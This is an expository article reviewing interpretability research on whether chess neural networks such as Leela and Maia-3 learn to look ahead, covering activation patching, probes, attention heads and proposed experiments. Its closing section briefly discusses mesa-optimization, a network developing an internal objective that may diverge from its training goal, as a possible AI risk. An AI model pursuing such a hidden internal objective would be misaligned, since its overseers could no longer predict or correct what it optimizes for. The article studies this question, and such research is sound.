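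"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them for positions in which rules of thumb would fail. It dropped a puzzle if a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, and kept it only if the large network gave each of them at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, with a probability of at least 50% from the tiny network. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

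In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the mate, its activations should contain information about the rook move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be in the activations for h4, the square where the rook will land.

They tested this with activation patching. They first ran the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, for example with a pawn added or removed. They chose an alteration that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network's predictions, so that simple patterns couldn't account for the difference. They then reran the real position, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the winning move dropped sharply, that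 square held information the network needed.

They measured the drop in log odds. If the move's probability falls from $p$ to $p'$, the drop is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

In layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) produced an average drop of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the current move, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle produced an average drop of only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

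The researchers also found a path by which this information reaches the current decision. An attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of the next move to that of the current move, from h4 to g6 in the example. Cutting this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

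Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the next move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. This suggests that the network also computes what the piece could do from that square.

Finally, they trained a probe to name the landing square of the player's next move. If $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$ and $t_1$ is the landing square of the current move, the probe gives square $y$ the probability

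$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

where $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned and $t_3$ is the square the player moves to on the third ply. The probe was right 92% of the time, against 15% on a network with random parameters. Such high accuracy is possible only because each puzzle has a single best line. Still, the probe and the interventions agree, and together they are good evidence of learned look-ahead in these positions.

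### How many moves ahead Leela reaches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh ply, which are the player's third and fourth moves. The fifth ply had a strong influence when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to, as after a sacrifice, and almost none when the fifth ply was itself a recapture. Similar patterns appeared around the third and, less clearly, the seventh ply. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network applies a general mechanism at different depths instead of separate rules for each.

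For the seventh ply, patching had a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. The evidence is therefore solid for the player's second move, reasonable for the third in some kinds of line, and weak for the fourth. In Cruz's abstract, "seven moves ahead" means seven moves by both players combined, including the one the network is about to choose.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles for positions in which the network had no clear preference between two lines, and found 609. Disturbing the landing square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares the lines. However, the results for each type of position come from only 36 to 111 puzzles.

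Cruz says that his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned thousands of two-move combinations as patterns might also mark the square where the second move lands. The network reuses one attention head at several depths, which is evidence against a simple catalogue of combinations but doesn't rule out more flexible patterns. Cruz suggests testing networks on unfamiliar positions or slightly changed rules, where stored combinations should help less than calculation.

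The selection of puzzles also limits the conclusion. Leela solved all of them, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17%. These experiments don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary middlegame positions.

Look-ahead doesn't guarantee a correct move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the solution but its final output didn't, and still found signs of look-ahead. The probe predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, cutting the single connection in layer 12 had a larger effect than cutting all the others in that head. The training target doesn't explain the errors, because Leela's own search gave the right move an average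 of 93.1% of its visits in these puzzles.

A wrong answer to a puzzle is poor evidence that a network did not look ahead, especially if its task is to predict the moves of players who would miss the solution.

### The argument from human calculation

Leela is trained to predict the outcome of a search, so its training rewards look-ahead directly. A network trained to imitate humans can be rewarded for look-ahead only through the moves the players choose. The argument for expecting such a reward is that strong players find some of their moves by calculating, and a network has to anticipate what the calculation will show to predict those moves better. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so it should produce look-ahead.

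Strong players calculate more when they have more time, but Allie and Maia-3 learned only from blitz games. A network trained on classical games would learn from moves that involved more calculation, but it would have far fewer games.

It is less certain that a network must anticipate the player's calculation to predict the move. A position often shows signs of a combination before it begins. For example, a king shut in by its own pawns and an enemy rook on an open file suggest a back-rank mate, and a network could learn to predict the rook move from those signs alone. Look-ahead improves prediction only when positions share the same signs but differ in whether the combination works.

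Suppose a sacrifice looks tempting in ten similar positions and works in one of them. A network without look-ahead can't tell them apart, so the best it can do is give the sacrifice the same probability in all ten. Look-ahead would let it give one probability where the sacrifice works and another where it doesn't. Write $q_1$ and $q_0$ for how often players choose the sacrifice in the two cases, $f$ for the share of positions in which it works, and $\bar q = f q_1 + (1-f) q_0$ for the overall frequency. If nothing else about the prediction changes, the lowest possible loss falls by

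$$\Delta L = H(\bar q) - f\,H(q_1) - (1-f)\,H(q_0)$$

where $H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$. In the table, $f$ is 0.1, and for the accuracy figures players who decline the sacrifice all choose the same other move.

| Players | Sacrifice when it works | Sacrifice when it fails | Fall in loss | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 0% | 0.229 | 6 points |
| Weak | 20% | 5% | 0.012 | none |

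Loss falls about 19 times as much for the strong players as for the weak ones. It still falls slightly for the weak players because even they choose the sacrifice more often when it works. Move-matching accuracy for weak players doesn't change, since the sacrifice is never their most popular choice. Look-ahead could therefore help a network predict weak players without affecting its accuracy.

The last step of the argument, from reward to look-ahead, also depends on the network having enough layers to do the computation. In Leela, information about the next move passes to the current one around layers 10 to 12. Maia-3 has eight layers, so it would have to complete the same steps in fewer layers, which may be possible for short lines.

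### How large the reward is

Jacob and colleagues found that adding 50 playouts of tree search to Maia produced about eleven more correct predictions per thousand moves at the 1900 level and two more at the 1100 level. If these gains measure what calculation contributes, they give a rough estimate of how much look-ahead helps in predicting human moves.

Training evidently does achieve improvements of around eleven per thousand, since giving Maia-3 earlier positions added 14 per thousand and enlarging it added 17. At 1100, by contrast, the reward may be too small for look-ahead to develop when easier improvements are available.

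Several things suggest that the true reward is larger than the search gains. With 30 legal moves and as many replies to each, fifty playouts can follow only a handful of lines to any depth. The search also judged positions with a value learned from human games, which may overlook tactics that the players found. If Maia already does some look-ahead in its single evaluation, search could add only the look-ahead it lacked. Accuracy also does not reflect improvements in the probabilities of less popular moves, such as those for the weak players in the table.

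However, the gains could overstate the value of look-ahead. A search combines many evaluations, which can correct errors unrelated to calculation, and each gain comes from the best of five settings. The trend in the gains is more informative than their size, and it supports the expectation that look-ahead helps more in predicting strong players' moves.

The larger versions of Maia-3 fit the same trend, since their advantage is greatest on strong players' moves. Monroe and colleagues write that earlier projects often used search to make up for weak predictions of strong play. A larger network might replace search by looking ahead internally, or it might just distinguish finer patterns. Accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which.

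### The case for recognition alone

A network probably doesn't need to look ahead to predict most human moves. People recapture, castle, develop pieces and move attacked ones, and a network can learn to predict all of this from the current position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia's policy alone predicted human moves much better than Stockfish or Leela, so predicting them doesn't depend mainly on calculating well. On this reading, recognition accounts for nearly everything a network can predict about human moves, and search adds only a little.

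The size of those gains is the best evidence for this view. Maia's success without tree search is weaker evidence, because Leela's policy also runs without tree search and still represents later moves. Even if recognition is enough for 98 moves in 100, a network could look ahead for the other two.

To study what Maia-3 represents, Monroe and colleagues broke the activations in two of its middle layers into thousands of features, using a method similar to the sparse autoencoder used on Maia-2. Because Maia-3 has a token for each square, they could see where on the board each feature was active. One feature marks squares from which the player's knight could give check, another marks squares to which a pawn could advance to attack a bishop, and a third marks an enemy king in danger of a back-rank mate.

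These features concern what a single move could do, which is more than where the pieces stand but less than a sequence of moves and replies. The researchers labelled only the first 20 features in each layer, out of 8,192 in all. They studied the fourth and fifth of eight layers, whereas the clearest signs of look-ahead in Leela were in the last third of the network. Maia-3 could therefore have features for longer lines that were not in this sample.

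### Tests nobody appears to have run

As far as is known, no one has published tests like Jenner and colleagues' for Maia, Maia-2, Maia-3 or Allie, or reported these networks' success on puzzles grouped by length of solution. Whether they look ahead is therefore untested. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 a mate-in-one puzzle, which has no reply to anticipate. Litman found a shift to later layers in Maia-3, but it was no larger for longer mates.

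Comparing solve rates on puzzles of different lengths would be the easiest test of whether a network looks ahead, but the results are easy to misread. A network must get every move right to solve a puzzle, so its solve rate can fall with length even if depth makes no difference to how well it finds each move. For example, a model that found each move 57% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 19% of three-move puzzles and 11% of four-move puzzles. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image and video models and not a human-imitation network, reports a similar decline. Its video model solved 92.2% of puzzles in which the player makes one move, 49.4% with two moves and 25.8% with three, and the rate fell further for four or more. This decline alone does not show that the model has trouble looking further ahead.

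The accuracy of the first move is more informative, because the player has to choose it before any of the line has appeared on the board. The video model's first-move accuracy fell from 92.2% in one-move puzzles, where the first move is the whole solution, to 57.4% in three-move puzzles, and was about the same in longer ones (57.1%). Counting equally good alternatives to the recorded solution as correct raised the overall solve rate only from 40.5% to 40.9%.

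Maia-3 should be compared with human players. Suppose players rated 2000 find the first move of four-move combinations 40% of the time, while Maia-3, set to 2000, gives that move an average probability of 10%. The network is then missing something those players calculate, unless the gap is the same at every solution length, which would point to a general weakness.

Activation patching would give more direct evidence, and Maia-3 suits this method well because it represents squares and scores moves much as Leela does. Jenner and colleagues had to retrain Leela to work without earlier positions, because altering a whole game history consistently is difficult, but Maia-3 already handles missing history. The method would be harder to apply to Maia-2, whose tokens represent features of the whole board, or to Allie, whose tokens represent moves.

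Maia-3's rating setting would allow a comparison that Leela can't provide. Researchers could patch the landing square of a later move in the same position at settings of 1100 and 2500. A much larger effect at 2500 would suggest that Maia-3 uses look-ahead mainly to imitate players who calculate. A similar effect at both settings would suggest that it looks ahead either way, and that other parts of the network determine how likely the player is to find the move. Finding no effect at any setting would be harder to interpret, because the network might be too small to look ahead. The 4-million-parameter network trained on Leela's games could serve as a control. If it showed look-ahead and the 5-million-parameter Maia-3 didn't, the most likely reason would be that Maia-3 was trained to predict human moves.

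### Look-ahead and mesa-optimization

Jenner and colleagues connect their work to mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that searches among possible outputs for the ones that do best by an objective represented inside it. They mention it as a possible source of new risks and suggest studying such risks on a small scale in Leela.

Look-ahead over a few moves wouldn't by itself establish mesa-optimization, because a network can represent one forced line and pass information back along it without comparing it with any other. Cruz's results on positions with two competing lines come closer to establishing it, but he didn't identify an internal score that the network uses to rank the lines. A network trained to imitate humans might also represent later moves as part of predicting the player. It could represent the rook move to h4 because a 1900-rated player is probably planning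 it, and use that only to predict the knight move that comes first. Any objective it had would then be to match the player, even when the player's plan loses.
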